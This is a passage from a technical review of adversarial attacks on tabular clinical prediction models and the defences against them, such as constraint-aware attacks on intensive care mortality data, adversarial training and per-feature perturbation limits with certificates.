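Mathov and colleagues use an embedding, a short list of numbers into which a neural network condenses each record. The five transfer attacks on the intensive care data follow their design, with an embedding of 16 numbers. The attacker minimises

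$$-\,\text{error}(x')+\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert_2$$

where $\phi$ turns a record into its embedding. The first part rewards a wrong prediction, and the second penalises an altered record whose embedding has moved away from the original's. This assumes that two records with similar embeddings are about equally coherent. The intensive care results give some reason to doubt it. All five transfer attacks used the same penalty, yet the isolation forest caught 50 to 65 percent of the successes when the attacker chose features at random and fewer than 30 percent when the attacker chose important ones. The embedding alone did not keep the records ordinary.

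Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, took explicit rules from the database itself. Their system searches for denial constraints, which are combinations of facts that should never hold together for a pair of records. With $h$ for height, $w$ for weight and $b$ for body mass index, one such rule for patients $p$ and $q$ would be

$$\text{never}\;\big(h_p\le h_q\ \text{ and }\ w_p\ge w_q\ \text{ and }\ b_p<b_q\big)$$

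A patient who is no taller than another and at least as heavy can't have a lower body mass index. If the database contains a real patient who is 1.75 m tall, weighs 95 kg and has an index of 31.0, the altered record of 101 kg and 30.0 breaks this rule. The program can detect this violation without using the formula for body mass index.

CaFA first alters a record with a version of projected gradient descent adapted to tables and designed to change as few features as possible. A logic solver then adjusts some features until the record satisfies every rule. CaFA assumes that a pattern is a real rule if nearly all records follow it. It allows exceptions in up to 1 percent of the data, so that a few typing errors don't disqualify a valid rule.

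Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the rules on bank customers' records. They measured how many real records satisfied all the rules and how many deliberately spoiled records the rules rejected.

| Rules kept | Real records that satisfy them all | Spoiled records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The trade-off resembles the one between loose and tight weight limits. Even the best compromise, 5,000 rules, would reject about one in nine real customers. If medical data behaved the same way, a hospital using such rules as a filter would question the records of a similar share of its patients.

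They also tested the rules by trying to rebuild 11 real phishing websites to match the altered records. With the best versions of the attack, they succeeded for about 55 percent of the sites. Using the mined rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible, because the search for rules had missed subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of link. Changing fewer values leaves fewer relations to break, and the same should be true of a medical record.

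Generative models offer a less explicit way to keep related values consistent. He and colleagues, who ran the diabetes experiments, later proposed an attack based on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn short codes into complete records. The attacker changes the code, and the network generates a full row from it. The method depends on the network producing only rows that resemble real patients' records.

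Causal models add a direction to each relation. Weight determines body mass index, and a change to the index alone should not alter the weight. In Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, the attacker first learns a network of causes and effects from the data. When a value changes, its effects change too:

$$x'_j=x_j+\nu_j+\big[f_j(\text{altered causes})-f_j(\text{original causes})\big]$$

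Here $f_j$ is the prediction of feature $j$ from its causes, averaged over several learned networks, and $\nu_j$ is any change the attacker makes directly to that feature. If the learned function matches the formula for body mass index, increasing the weight from 92 to 101 kg automatically raises the index from 30.0 to 33.0.

The causal method avoids the regression method's problem because its bracket contains a difference between two predictions. Suppose an alteration raises the predicted arterial pressure from 95 to 97 for the man whose actual pressure is 110. The regression method would record 97, while the causal method would add 2 and record 112, keeping his pressure 15 above the prediction, as it was before.

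The attacker's direct changes can still break the learned relations, so Zhou and colleagues limit how much the record's misfit can grow. In their main experiments, the allowed increase equals the misfit of a typical training record. A patient's record with typical misfit could therefore end up with twice as much, so the limit is not strict.

They ran all these approaches except the embedding attack on the WiDS intensive care data, against five neural networks. The accuracy figures below are averages over the five. The baseline is plain projected gradient descent, which does nothing to keep values consistent.

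| Attack | Source of the relations | Accuracy under attack (76.5% before) | Successful alterations flagged by an isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | None | 62.9% | 90.4% |
| Variational autoencoder | Generative model | 61.1% | 92.7% |
| CaFA | Mined rules | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Causal model | 40.2% | 33.7% |

The causal attack did the most damage and was the hardest to detect, but the damage varied widely between networks. One network's accuracy fell from 79.7 percent to 1.2 percent, while another's fell only from 77.6 percent to 67.6 percent. The generative attack was no better than the baseline at evading the detector, which is surprising for a method meant to keep records near real data. However, the creators of a rival method ran this attack and may not have found its best settings.

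The design of the accuracy comparison also favours the causal attack. Zhou and colleagues counted an alteration as a failure if it departed too far from the relations their own method had learned, and the other attacks were not built to respect those relations. The isolation forest is a more neutral test. Consistent changes can also be large. Under the distance limit they used, an attacker could move a single feature by half of its range.

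The learned relations may not be causal. The method assumes that the data show which values cause which and that no chain of causes leads back to its start, but such loops are common in intensive care. For example, low blood pressure leads a doctor to give a drug, which raises the blood pressure. On invented data with known equations, Zhou and colleagues deliberately reversed the direction of some learned causal relations. For one dataset, the model's accuracy under attack stayed below 35 percent, but the score for breaking the true equations rose from 0.08 in the ordinary test to 9.2. The attack can therefore work well with the wrong causal model, so its success is not evidence that the altered records make medical sense.

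### Attackers who expect a detector

None of the seven attacks in the intensive care study tried to avoid the detectors, so their detection rates apply to attackers who don't know that anybody is checking. An attacker who knew about the detectors would be caught less often.

The isolation forest caught about 96 percent of the boundary attack's successes, so about one in 25 passed. An attacker with similar patient data could train their own isolation forest, produce several altered versions of a record and submit only one that passes. If each version had an independent 4 percent chance of passing, the attacker would need 25 on average. That would take between 23,000 and 88,000 queries, still fewer than HopSkipJump needs for one record. The estimate is rough, because some patients may be much harder to disguise than others and the attacker's detector may flag different records from the hospital's.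 But it suggests that a 96 percent detection rate offers little protection against an attacker who can test records before submitting them.

Sardar, Islam and colleagues measured part of this effect in *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model*, published in September 2026. They used language models that read each table row as text, and trained them with differential privacy, which adds noise so that a model reveals little about any individual in its training data. The noise also made the models give more weight to features that should matter little, such as country of birth in census records or insurance type in hospital records.

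Their informed attacker knows which features have gained attention and changes those. Each new value must also be plausible given the rest of the row. The score for a set $F$ of changed features is

$$S(x')=\prod_{j\in F}P\big(x'_j\mid \text{all other values in the row}\big)$$

and the attacker accepts only rows that score at least as high as the lowest 1 percent of real records. To compute the score, the attacker needs public statistics on which values occur together, and these may not exist for a specialised hospital.

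Sardar and colleagues report the detection results as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen altered record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The results are for census data.

| Detector | Projected gradient descent | Plausible changes to random features | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
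| Detector trained on gradient attacks | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Isolation forest plus attention check | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

A hospital that had tested its isolation forest only against gradient attacks would have expected a score of 0.95, but would have got 0.65 against this attack. Most of the drop came from making the changes plausible, since knowing which features had gained attention lowered the score only from 0.70 to 0.65. The attacker knew nothing about the detector. This isolation forest examined the model's internal representation of each record, while the one in the intensive care study examined the raw values, so the size of the drop may differ there.

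The same researchers applied their method to MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records, with death in hospital as the outcome. They report that the detectors ranked in the same order on this data. The informed attack averaged 241 queries per record, a tiny fraction of the number HopSkipJump used on the WiDS data.

The combined detector in the last row of the table remained effective because it also checks how the model divides its attention between important and unimportant features. An attacker who knows this can try to keep the division normal, but has to see or estimate the model's attention to do so. Sardar and colleagues tested such an attacker and report that their conclusions still hold.

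## Intensive care survival: attacks and defences measured with the limits enforced

Learned relations can make an altered record look more ordinary, but they don't guarantee that it obeys any particular rule. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) wrote the rules down and counted every altered record that broke one as a failed attack. One of their four datasets is a fuller version of the WiDS intensive care data, with 91,713 patients and 186 features. In *TabularBench*, they used the same attack to compare more than 200 models and defences on five datasets.

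In both studies, the attacker alters only the records of patients who died and tries to make the model predict survival. "Accuracy" here therefore means the share of patients who died whom the model predicts to die. It does not include survivors whom the model wrongly predicts to die.

### The rules and the budget

The attack accepts four kinds of limit: immutable features, a range for each feature, a type for each feature (such as whole numbers only) and relations between features. For the intensive care data, the two papers report 30 relations in some places and 31 in others, and describe them all as linear. They don't list the relations or name the immutable features, which are defined in the accompanying software, so a doctor can't judge from the papers alone whether the limits make sense.

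The rules for the survival data are probably similar to those in PiShield's *Tabular data generation*, which uses related intensive care data from WiDS to predict diabetes. It has 31 linear inequalities. For example, a patient's highest haemoglobin must not be below the lowest. No linear rule can express the formula for body mass index, so these rules would miss the inconsistent patient from the previous section.

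The budget is a straight-line distance of 0.5 across all features combined. The papers don't state the scale, but a code example in TabularBench uses min-max scaling, where 1 is a feature's full range. On that scale, an attacker can make one large change or many small ones. The table assumes, for illustration, that weights run from 40 to 180 kg and heart rates from 50 to 170 beats a minute.

| Features changed equally | Share of each range | Change in weight | Change in heart rate |
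|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70 kg | 60 beats a minute |
| 4 | 25% | 35 kg | 30 beats a minute |
| 25 | 10% | 14 kg | 12 beats a minute |
| 100 | 5% | 7 kg | 6 beats a minute |

A nurse would notice the change in the first row but perhaps none of the changes in the last, yet all four use the same budget.

The budget restricts changes to categories much more than changes to numbers. Changing a "no" to a "yes" moves that column by 1, twice the whole budget. If each diagnosis has its own column, replacing one diagnosis with another changes two columns, a distance of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. On this reading, the attacker can add 70 kg to a patient's weight but can't change a diagnosis code. Simonetto and colleagues chose the straight-line distance because it is the most established measure, and they note that nobody has compared the alternatives with human judgement.

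### From a broken rule to a penalty

A gradient search needs to know how badly a record breaks a rule, and in which direction to move to fix it. The attack therefore turns each relation into a penalty, a number that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as it moves further away. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an earlier preprint, give the conversions:

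| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a\le b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b)$ |
| $a=b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a$ must be one of several values | Distance to the nearest of them |
| Two rules must both hold | Sum of the two penalties |
| At least one of two rules must hold | The smaller penalty |

The attacker then looks for the altered record with the highest score:

$$S(x')=L(\theta,x',y)-\sum_k \text{penalty}_k(x')$$

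The first term is the model's error, and the second subtracts the penalties for all the broken rules.

Suppose a patient's lowest haemoglobin was 9.5 g/dL and the highest was 11.0. The attacker raises the lowest value to 12.0, which increases the model's error by 0.6. The lowest value is now above the highest, so the penalty is 1.0 and the score falls by 0.4. If the attacker also raises the highest value to 12.5, the record obeys the rule and the penalty disappears, although both values are false.

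### The gradient stage and the slower search

The first stage is a version of projected gradient descent called CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent). It runs for ten rounds:

1. Start from the true record. A separate attempt starts from a random point within the budget.
2. Take a projected gradient step in the direction that raises the score, within the budget.
3. Blend the new move with a quarter of the previous one, which helps the search to keep going in a useful direction.
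4. Repair any rule that gives a formula for a feature, by recalculating that feature from the others.
5. At set points, halve the step size if the score has stopped improving reliably.

In an example from the TabularBench documentation, the first of three values must equal the sum of the other two, so the software corrects the row 0, 1, 2 to 3, 1, 2.

An inequality gives no such formula. If the lowest haemoglobin is above the highest, the inequality doesn't determine which value to change or by how much, so the repair step can't correct the error and only the penalty discourages it. This probably explains why removing the repair step made almost no difference on the intensive care data. Removing the adjustable step size weakened the gradient attack much more, leaving one model with an accuracy of 42.3 percent instead of 10.2 percent.

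A penalty discourages rule violations but doesn't prevent them, and a repair can push a record back outside the budget. The software therefore checks every result at the end and counts an attack as successful only if the model is wrong, every rule holds and the distance from the true record is at most 0.5.

If the gradient stage fails on a patient, a genetic search called MOEVA takes over. In each of 100 generations, it creates 100 new candidate records from earlier ones and keeps the candidates that do best at lowering the model's confidence in the correct answer, staying close to the true record and reducing the penalties. MOEVA needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on decision trees, which have no useful gradient. The two stages make up the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA).

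On the intensive care data, the gradient stage caused most of the loss in accuracy. Adding MOEVA lowered the accuracy of four of the five neural networks by only another 1 to 2 points, and of the fifth by 5. On botnet traffic, the gradient stage never succeeded, but MOEVA reduced one model's accuracy from 96.1 percent to zero. Running the faster gradient stage first saves time. The full attack took 25 to 59 seconds per 1,000 intensive care records, compared with 48 to 77 for MOEVA alone.

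### What happens when the attacker doesn't know the rules

The five neural networks differ mainly in how they handle features. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, the mechanism behind language models, to select which features to combine. STG learns to ignore some features, and RLN learns how strongly to restrain each of its weights. VIME is first trained to fill in hidden values. The table gives TabularBench's results for ordinary and adversarial training. The last column is the attack success rate for an attacker who knows the rules, as a share of the deaths the model predicted correctly before the attack.

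| Model | Training | No attack | Attacker doesn't know the rules | Attacker knows the rules | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | Ordinary | 75.5% | 74.6% | 45.9% | 39% |
| RLN | Ordinary | 77.5% | 77.1% | 60.9% | 21% |
| VIME | Ordinary | 72.3% | 71.3% | 50.3% | 30% |
| STG | Ordinary | 77.6% | 77.3% | 63.8% | 18% |
| TabNet | Ordinary | 79.7% | 73.1% | 5.3% | 93% |
| TabTransformer | Adversarial | 77.3% | 76.7% | 65.1% | 16% |
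| RLN | Adversarial | 78.0% | 77.3% | 66.6% | 15% |
| VIME | Adversarial | 72.1% | 72.1% | 52.1% | 28% |
| STG | Adversarial | 62.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 28% |
| TabNet | Adversarial | 98.4% | 82.5% | 58.4% | 41% |

(TabularBench's main results give 50.3 percent for STG with ordinary training. That is also VIME's figure, so it is probably a copying error. The detailed results and the earlier paper both give 63.8.)

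The attacker who ignores the rules does worse because TabularBench counts a record that breaks a rule as a failure, even when the attacker wasn't trying to obey the rules. This is consistent with the principle that an attacker with more options can't be weaker, since both attackers have the same permitted set and only one takes its limits into account.

These columns therefore measure the value of knowing the rules, not the protection the rules give. Measuring that protection would also require the attack's success rate without any rule checks, which neither paper reports for the intensive care data.

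The results show that a weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. Simonetto and colleagues also tried an older gradient attack with penalties and LowProFool, which changed nearly every diabetes prediction when there were no such rules. On the intensive care data, LowProFool didn't reduce the accuracy of any of the five models, and the older attack reduced it by at most 3.7 points. A hospital that had tested TabNet with only these two attacks would have thought it safe, although CAA changed 93 percent of TabNet's correct predictions of death.

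### The effect of a larger budget

Simonetto and colleagues repeated the attack with different budgets while keeping the rules in force. The figures are accuracy under attack after ordinary training.

| Model | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 61.9% | 45.9% | 22.6% | 2.6% |
| RLN | 69.8% | 60.9% | 41.5% | 2.2% |
| VIME | 61.4% | 50.3% | 27.8% | 8.4% |
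| STG | 70.3% | 63.8% | 50.2% | 7.8% |
| TabNet | 29.4% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

At a budget of 5, the attacker could change 25 features by their full range, so the distance limit hardly restricts the attack. The attacker must still obey the 30 or so relations, the ranges and the immutable features, but the models miss more than nine in ten deaths. On these data, the rules do little to protect the models without a tight limit on the size of the change, which a hospital can't enforce for a new patient.

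TabNet's accuracy rises from 1.9 to 5.2 percent between the last two budgets because the attack searched the larger space less thoroughly.

### Adversarial training and models that predict death for everyone

Adversarial training ruined TabNet, even though it raised the model's accuracy under attack from 5.3 to 58.4 percent, the largest gain among the models compared. TabularBench's detailed results show that the trained model catches 98.4 percent of deaths only because it predicts death for almost everyone, including more than 98 percent of survivors.

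The fault is easy to miss because the attack involves only patients who died. Of TabularBench's 70 models for the intensive care data, 15 did no better, or barely better, than chance at telling deaths from survivals, yet ten of these had 100 percent accuracy under attack. Simonetto and colleagues recognise the problem and leave such failed models out of their main comparisons, but the earlier paper's table on adversarial training includes TabNet's 58.4 percent without a warning.

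STG shows the reverse. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy under attack from 63.8 to 45.2 percent because the model predicted death less readily. The share of its death predictions that were correct rose from 26 to 38 percent, and its ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed. A lower cut-off might recover many of the missed deaths, but it would also produce more false alarms.

TabTransformer had the clearest real gain. Its accuracy under attack rose by 19 points, while the share of its death predictions that were correct fell only from 28.7 to 27.2 percent. RLN gained about 6 points and VIME about 2, also with little change in false alarms. A fairer comparison would adjust every model's cut-off so that each wrongly flags the same share of survivors before attacking them.

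### Adding synthetic patients

TabularBench also tested whether synthetic records make adversarial training more effective. Five of the six methods for generating these records use a model trained to imitate the real data. TVAE is a variational autoencoder, and GOGGLE learns a network of dependencies between features. CTGAN, TableGAN and WGAN train one network to create records and another to distinguish them from real ones. The sixth method, Cutmix, splices half of one patient's features into the record of another patient with the same outcome.

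These are the results for adversarial training on the intensive care data, with accuracy before the attack in parentheses. TabNet is missing because its adversarially trained versions all failed.

| Synthetic records | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% (77.3%) | 66.6% (78.0%) | 52.1% (72.1%) | 45.2% (62.6%) |
| TVAE | 66.7% (74.7%) | 71.1% (77.5%) | 61.8% (72.1%) | 59.8% (67.7%) |
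| GOGGLE | 67.5% (76.5%) | 69.1% (78.3%) | 59.2% (70.2%) | 66.0% (78.8%) |
| CTGAN | 68.1% (78.1%) | Failed | Failed | 73.8% (85.3%) |
| TableGAN | 62.2% (72.6%) | 66.1% (76.0%) | 42.3% (55.3%) | 56.6% (68.9%) |
| WGAN | 65.2% (76.5%) | 67.6% (77.6%) | 60.6% (71.5%) | 46.4% (62.6%) |
| Cutmix | 50.8% (60.0%) | 59.9% (68.1%) | 43.5% (54.3%) | 41.2% (53.2%) |

The highest figure, 73.8 percent, came from STG with CTGAN, but only 19 percent of that model's death predictions were correct, half the share for STG with adversarial training alone. VIME with TVAE had a more convincing result. Its accuracy under attack rose by almost 10 points while its accuracy before the attack stayed the same, although the share of its death predictions that were correct fell from 29 to 26 percent.

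Cutmix was often the best method across all the datasets, but it made every model worse on this one. One possible reason is that splicing two patients' records can combine one person's lowest blood pressure with another's highest. The models also predicted death much less often, which accounts for part of the drop in performance.

Synthetic records without adversarial training rarely helped. TVAE raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 45.9 to 49.3 percent, but the other five methods reduced it.

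### Decision trees and foundation models

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on two tree models and two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on huge numbers of invented tables. It then makes predictions for a hospital without changing its weights, by reading the new patient's record together with up to 10,000 of the hospital's past records, called the context.

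| Model | No attack | Gradient stage only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 80.4% | Not applicable | 35.7% |
| Random forest | 49.3% | Not applicable | 11.0% |
| TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |

All four models did worse under attack than every neural network in the earlier table except TabNet. The genetic search had a larger effect here, lowering TabPFNv2's accuracy by a further 18 points. Running the search for more generations lowered the accuracy of both foundation models again, so these figures overstate their robustness.

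Foundation models could also help an attacker who can't see inside the hospital's model. Djilani and colleagues altered records to mislead TabICL, then gave the same records to XGBoost, whose accuracy fell from 80.4 to 56.7 percent. None of the other seven substitute models they tried lowered XGBoost's accuracy more. Such an attacker doesn't need much data. When TabPFNv2 was the target, an attacker with the same type of model but a tenth of the context, about 1,000 patients, reduced its accuracy to 36.9 percent, compared with 30.8 percent with the full context.

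Djilani and colleagues defended these models by replacing records in the context with altered versions that kept their correct labels. This raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under attack from 30.8 to 51.5 percent and TabICL's from 30.5 to 54.7 percent, with little loss on unaltered records. Ordinary adversarial training, which changes the weights, barely helped. The new defence is promising because a hospital could apply it without retraining the model. But the researchers tested it with the same attack it prepares the model for, and RLN with adversarial training still did better, at 66.6 percent.

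*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for TabPFN. Across 49 datasets, TabPFN had a higher average score than XGBoost under all eight kinds of interference tested, including poisoned training data and distorted features. Its average lead was between 0.014 and 0.046, compared with 0.026 on clean data. A model that copes well with general damage to a dataset may still be vulnerable to an attacker who searches for the worst change to one patient's record.

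Such tests no longer need much specialist labour. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave AI agents a written specification for a security audit that included a one-step gradient attack on models of intensive care mortality and breast cancer. Two of the three AI models each completed all 18 of their runs correctly, at total costs of $8 and $12. Somebody still has to choose limits for the attack that make medical sense.

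### Do rules protect a model?

Two papers by overlapping teams seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether constraints make a domain more robust. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) concluded that constraints "do not appear to make a domain robust". In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) described constrained domains as naturally more robust than unconstrained ones such as images. Both papers studied computer security instead of medicine, the first using records of network traffic and the second using network traffic and phishing data.

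In the 2020 study, the rules came mostly from network protocols. For example, a connection that uses one protocol can't carry flags that belong to another. The attack changed one influential feature at a time and skipped changes that would break a rule. It misled the models more than 95 percent of the time, about as often as attacks on images. An attacker who controlled only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half of the time.

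For the 2021 study, Sheatsley and colleagues learned more general rules from the data. Their method starts with every possible rule and deletes each one that a real record breaks. Suppose a medical table records whether each patient is male and whether they are pregnant. The method starts with four rules, each forbidding one combination of these values. Records of pregnant women, women who are not pregnant and men who are not pregnant each break one rule, so only the rule forbidding pregnant men remains. A single typing error could delete that rule too, because the method assumes that the data contain no mistakes.

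Up to 82 percent of the altered records from standard attacks broke the learned rules. A logic solver then changed those records until they obeyed the rules or the attacker's budget ran out. In one experiment, enforcing the rules restored the model's accuracy by 34 percent.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. The 82 percent describes attackers who ignore the rules, so it is little guide to what they could do if they tried to obey them. Even the largest improvement in any experiment, 34 percent, can still leave many successful attacks. The five-feature result also depends on the study's measure of change, which counted the features that changed but not how far each one moved, so the attacker could give each of the five any legal value. On the scale used for the intensive care data, changing five features by their full range is a distance of 2.24,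 more than four times the usual budget.

In the intensive care models given ordinary training, the attacker who didn't know the rules had only 2 to 9 percent as many successes as the one who did. Either most of the uninformed attacker's misleading records broke a rule, or that attack was poor at finding misleading records. The informed attacker still changed 18 to 93 percent of the same models' correct predictions.

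Rules therefore protect best against an attacker who doesn't know them. A network protocol is public, and anyone can guess that a patient's lowest haemoglobin can't be above the highest. An attacker with similar records can also learn less obvious rules from the data, as Sheatsley and colleagues did.

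## Training a model with a separate limit for each feature

Simonetto and colleagues trained their intensive care models against a simulated attacker that could change any mixture of features, as long as the altered record stayed within a single distance limit. A developer who knows how much each feature can plausibly change can give each one its own limit during training. For example, the limit might be 15 mmHg for a recorded blood pressure and zero for age.

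### The worst case for a linear model

A linear model computes a score $z=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$. Suppose an attacker can change feature $j$ by at most $c_j$ in either direction. A perturbation $\delta$ then shifts the score by at most

$$\Big|\sum_j w_j\delta_j\Big|\;\le\;\sum_j|w_j|\,|\delta_j|\;\le\;\sum_j|w_j|\,c_j$$

The attacker reaches this maximum by moving every feature to its limit in whichever direction helps. The worst shift is therefore the sum, over all features, of the absolute weight times the limit. For the clinic's model in the first section, with limits of 0 years, 3 kg and 15 mmHg, it is 0.05 × 0 + 0.03 × 3 + 0.02 × 15, or 0.39. A shift of this size can move a patient with a score of 0.22 below the cut-off of zero, but the developer can prove without a search that a patient with a score of 0.40 will stay above it.

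The formula also solves the inner maximum in adversarial training. With labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1 and the usual loss for logistic regression, the developer minimises

$$\sum_i\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y_iz_i+\sum_j|w_j|\,c_j\big)\Big)$$

Training now penalizes each unit of weight on a feature in proportion to that feature's limit, so the model relies more on features that the attacker can barely change. If the limits are wrong, the model shifts towards the wrong features.

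For example, two invented models use only age and systolic pressure and are equally accurate on unaltered records, which is possible because blood pressure tends to rise with age. The uniform bound is 0.25 standard deviations, using each feature's standard deviation from the first section.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per year of age | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Weight per mmHg | 0.01 | 0.04 |
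| Worst shift under the uniform bound (3.75 years, 5 mmHg) | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| Worst shift under the clinician's limits (0 years, 15 mmHg) | 0.15 | 0.60 |

A developer who trains with the uniform bound will prefer model B, even though it is four times as vulnerable to altered values in the hospital. Most of model A's apparent weakness comes from a change in age that nobody can make, and the bound leaves out most of the blood pressure changes that are possible. For example, if a patient's score is 0.40 above the cut-off, the uniform bound certifies the patient under both models, but lowering the recorded blood pressure by 11 mmHg reverses model B's decision.

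### How Erdemir and colleagues set the limits

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replaced the usual bound $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$ with

$$\lVert\Omega\,\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix chosen by the developer. If $\Omega$ has entries only on its diagonal, feature $j$ can move by at most $\varepsilon/\Omega_{jj}$, so a large entry means a tight limit.

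Erdemir and colleagues tried several ways to choose the matrix. One sets each limit in proportion to the feature's correlation with the outcome, and another uses SHAP importance in the same way. Both give the widest limits to the features that matter most, because the aim was to harden the model where it is most sensitive. LowProFool restricts those features most, because Ballet and colleagues wanted changes that escape notice. Neither approach ensures that changes are plausible. In a model of hospital deaths, age would probably correlate strongly with the outcome, so the correlation rule would give one of its widest limits to a feature that an attacker can't change.

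Another option is to limit the Mahalanobis distance, which lets two features that normally rise together move further in the same direction than in opposite directions. This is the distance that He and colleagues used to score their attacks on diabetes records. Erdemir and colleagues computed the correlations between features either from all the data or only from the class the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files. They also tried masking, which blocks all changes to features that experts consider impossible for the attacker to change.

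The projection step changes to match. After each gradient step, if $\lVert\Omega\delta\rVert$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the developer shrinks the whole perturbation:

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\delta}{\lVert\Omega\delta\rVert_p}$$

Suppose the limits are 3 kg and 15 mmHg, and a step lowers the weight by 6 kg and the pressure by 15 mmHg. In units of the limits, the changes are 2 and 1, with a straight-line length of 2.24. Dividing both changes by 2.24 reduces them to 2.7 kg and 6.7 mmHg. The L-infinity version, which clips each change separately, would give 3 kg and 15 mmHg. The experiments used the straight-line version, so an attacker in training could change one feature by its full limit only by leaving the others unchanged. The developer would have to use the L-infinity version to get fully independent limits.

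### Results on malware, credit and spam

Erdemir and colleagues tested the method on malicious software, loan applications and spam accounts on Twitter, none of which are medical. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the limits so that the training changes had about the same average size under each method. The table shows the share of altered records that the model still caught. Its separate limits are the Mahalanobis ones, which are computed from the class the attacker imitates.

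| Data | Average size of training changes | Ordinary training | One bound | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 6.7 | 73% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| Windows malware | 25 | 73% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| PDF malware | 1 | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Credit | 0.3 | 60% | 66.4% | 69.0% |
| Credit | 1 | 60% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Spam | 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 67.9% |
| Spam | 0.7 | 17.5% | 89.6% | 89.1% |
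| Spam | 1 | 17.5% | 87.3% | 92.5% |

Separate limits usually helped, though not in the spam test at 0.7, and most of the protection came from adversarial training of any kind. The credit results are also less reliable than they look. The test used 155 altered applications, so a gain of 2.6 percentage points is about four applicants. Approving everyone would be right about 70 percent of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 people in the dataset are good risks. The ordinary model was right 69.7 percent of the time, and the adversarially trained models were right about 65 percent of the time at the largest setting.

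Masking gave by far the best result on Windows malware, catching 95.8 percent of the altered files at an average size of 25. None of the statistical methods beat the single bound by more than 1.3 points. The attacks pad a file with extra bytes, which affects only three groups of features. Erdemir and colleagues had seen this and allowed changes to those groups alone. This is the best case, since a hospital wouldn't know its attacker that well. Still, the result suggests that a hospital would gain more from working out which columns a person can alter than from estimating correlations.

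They also measured how realistic the altered spam accounts were. The average squared Mahalanobis distance from the original was 1.28 with separate limits and 2.1 with one bound. This is weak evidence that separate limits produce more realistic accounts, because the method itself limits this distance.

More surprisingly, separate limits also helped against attacks that were not constrained by them. At the largest training size, the model with separate limits caught 98.4 percent of the accounts altered by DeepFool, compared with 64.5 percent for the model with one bound.

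### A Parkinson's study without a bound

Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, describe their prediction of Parkinson's disease as adversarially robust. They used about 1,080 participants from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, a long-running international study. The paper includes no adversarial training on altered records and sets no limit on how far a patient's values may move, so it doesn't supply the test on medical data that Erdemir and colleagues left out.

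Instead, they simulated damaged data by reversing 5 percent of the training labels, or roughly 43 diagnoses, and by adding a column that agreed 90 percent of the time with a sensitive attribute such as race. The method they label "adversarial" for their neural network is adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict the sensitive attribute and penalises the first when the prediction is correct. It narrowed the gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions, a measure of fairness, from 9.4 to 3.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 76.3 to 74.9 percent.

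So there is no bound whose clinical meaning we could judge. The closest thing is the 5 percent, which counts reversed labels but does not measure whether they are believable, and many would not be. On the Hoehn and Yahr scale of Parkinson's severity, the healthy participants averaged 0.00 and the patients 1.66. A rule that no healthy participant may have a stage above zero would probably expose most of the patients relabelled as healthy.

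The reported damage is also hard to interpret. Muhammad and colleagues attribute a fall in a decision tree's accuracy from 81.5 to 71.1 percent to the reversed labels, but the table lists 81.5 percent as the result without the fairness method and 71.1 percent as the result with it. Another table lists a recall of 70 percent and a true positive rate of 0.05 for the same model, although recall and true positive rate are the same quantity.

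### Certificates for separate limits

For a linear model, the worst-shift formula is already a certificate, because it covers every permitted alteration. For a neural network, a developer can apply the same formula layer by layer, a method called interval propagation:

1. For each unit in the first layer, compute its value on the true record. Add and subtract the sum of absolute weights times limits to get an interval.
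2. Pass both ends of the interval through the unit's activation function, which typically replaces negative values with zero.
3. Use these intervals as the limits for the next layer, and repeat up to the final score.
4. If the final interval lies entirely on one side of the cut-off, no permitted alteration can change the decision.

Separate limits need no special treatment because they are used only in the first step. The appendix to *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* gives the general form, in which $\varepsilon\lVert\Omega^{-1}w\rVert_q$ replaces the sum, where $1/p+1/q=1$.

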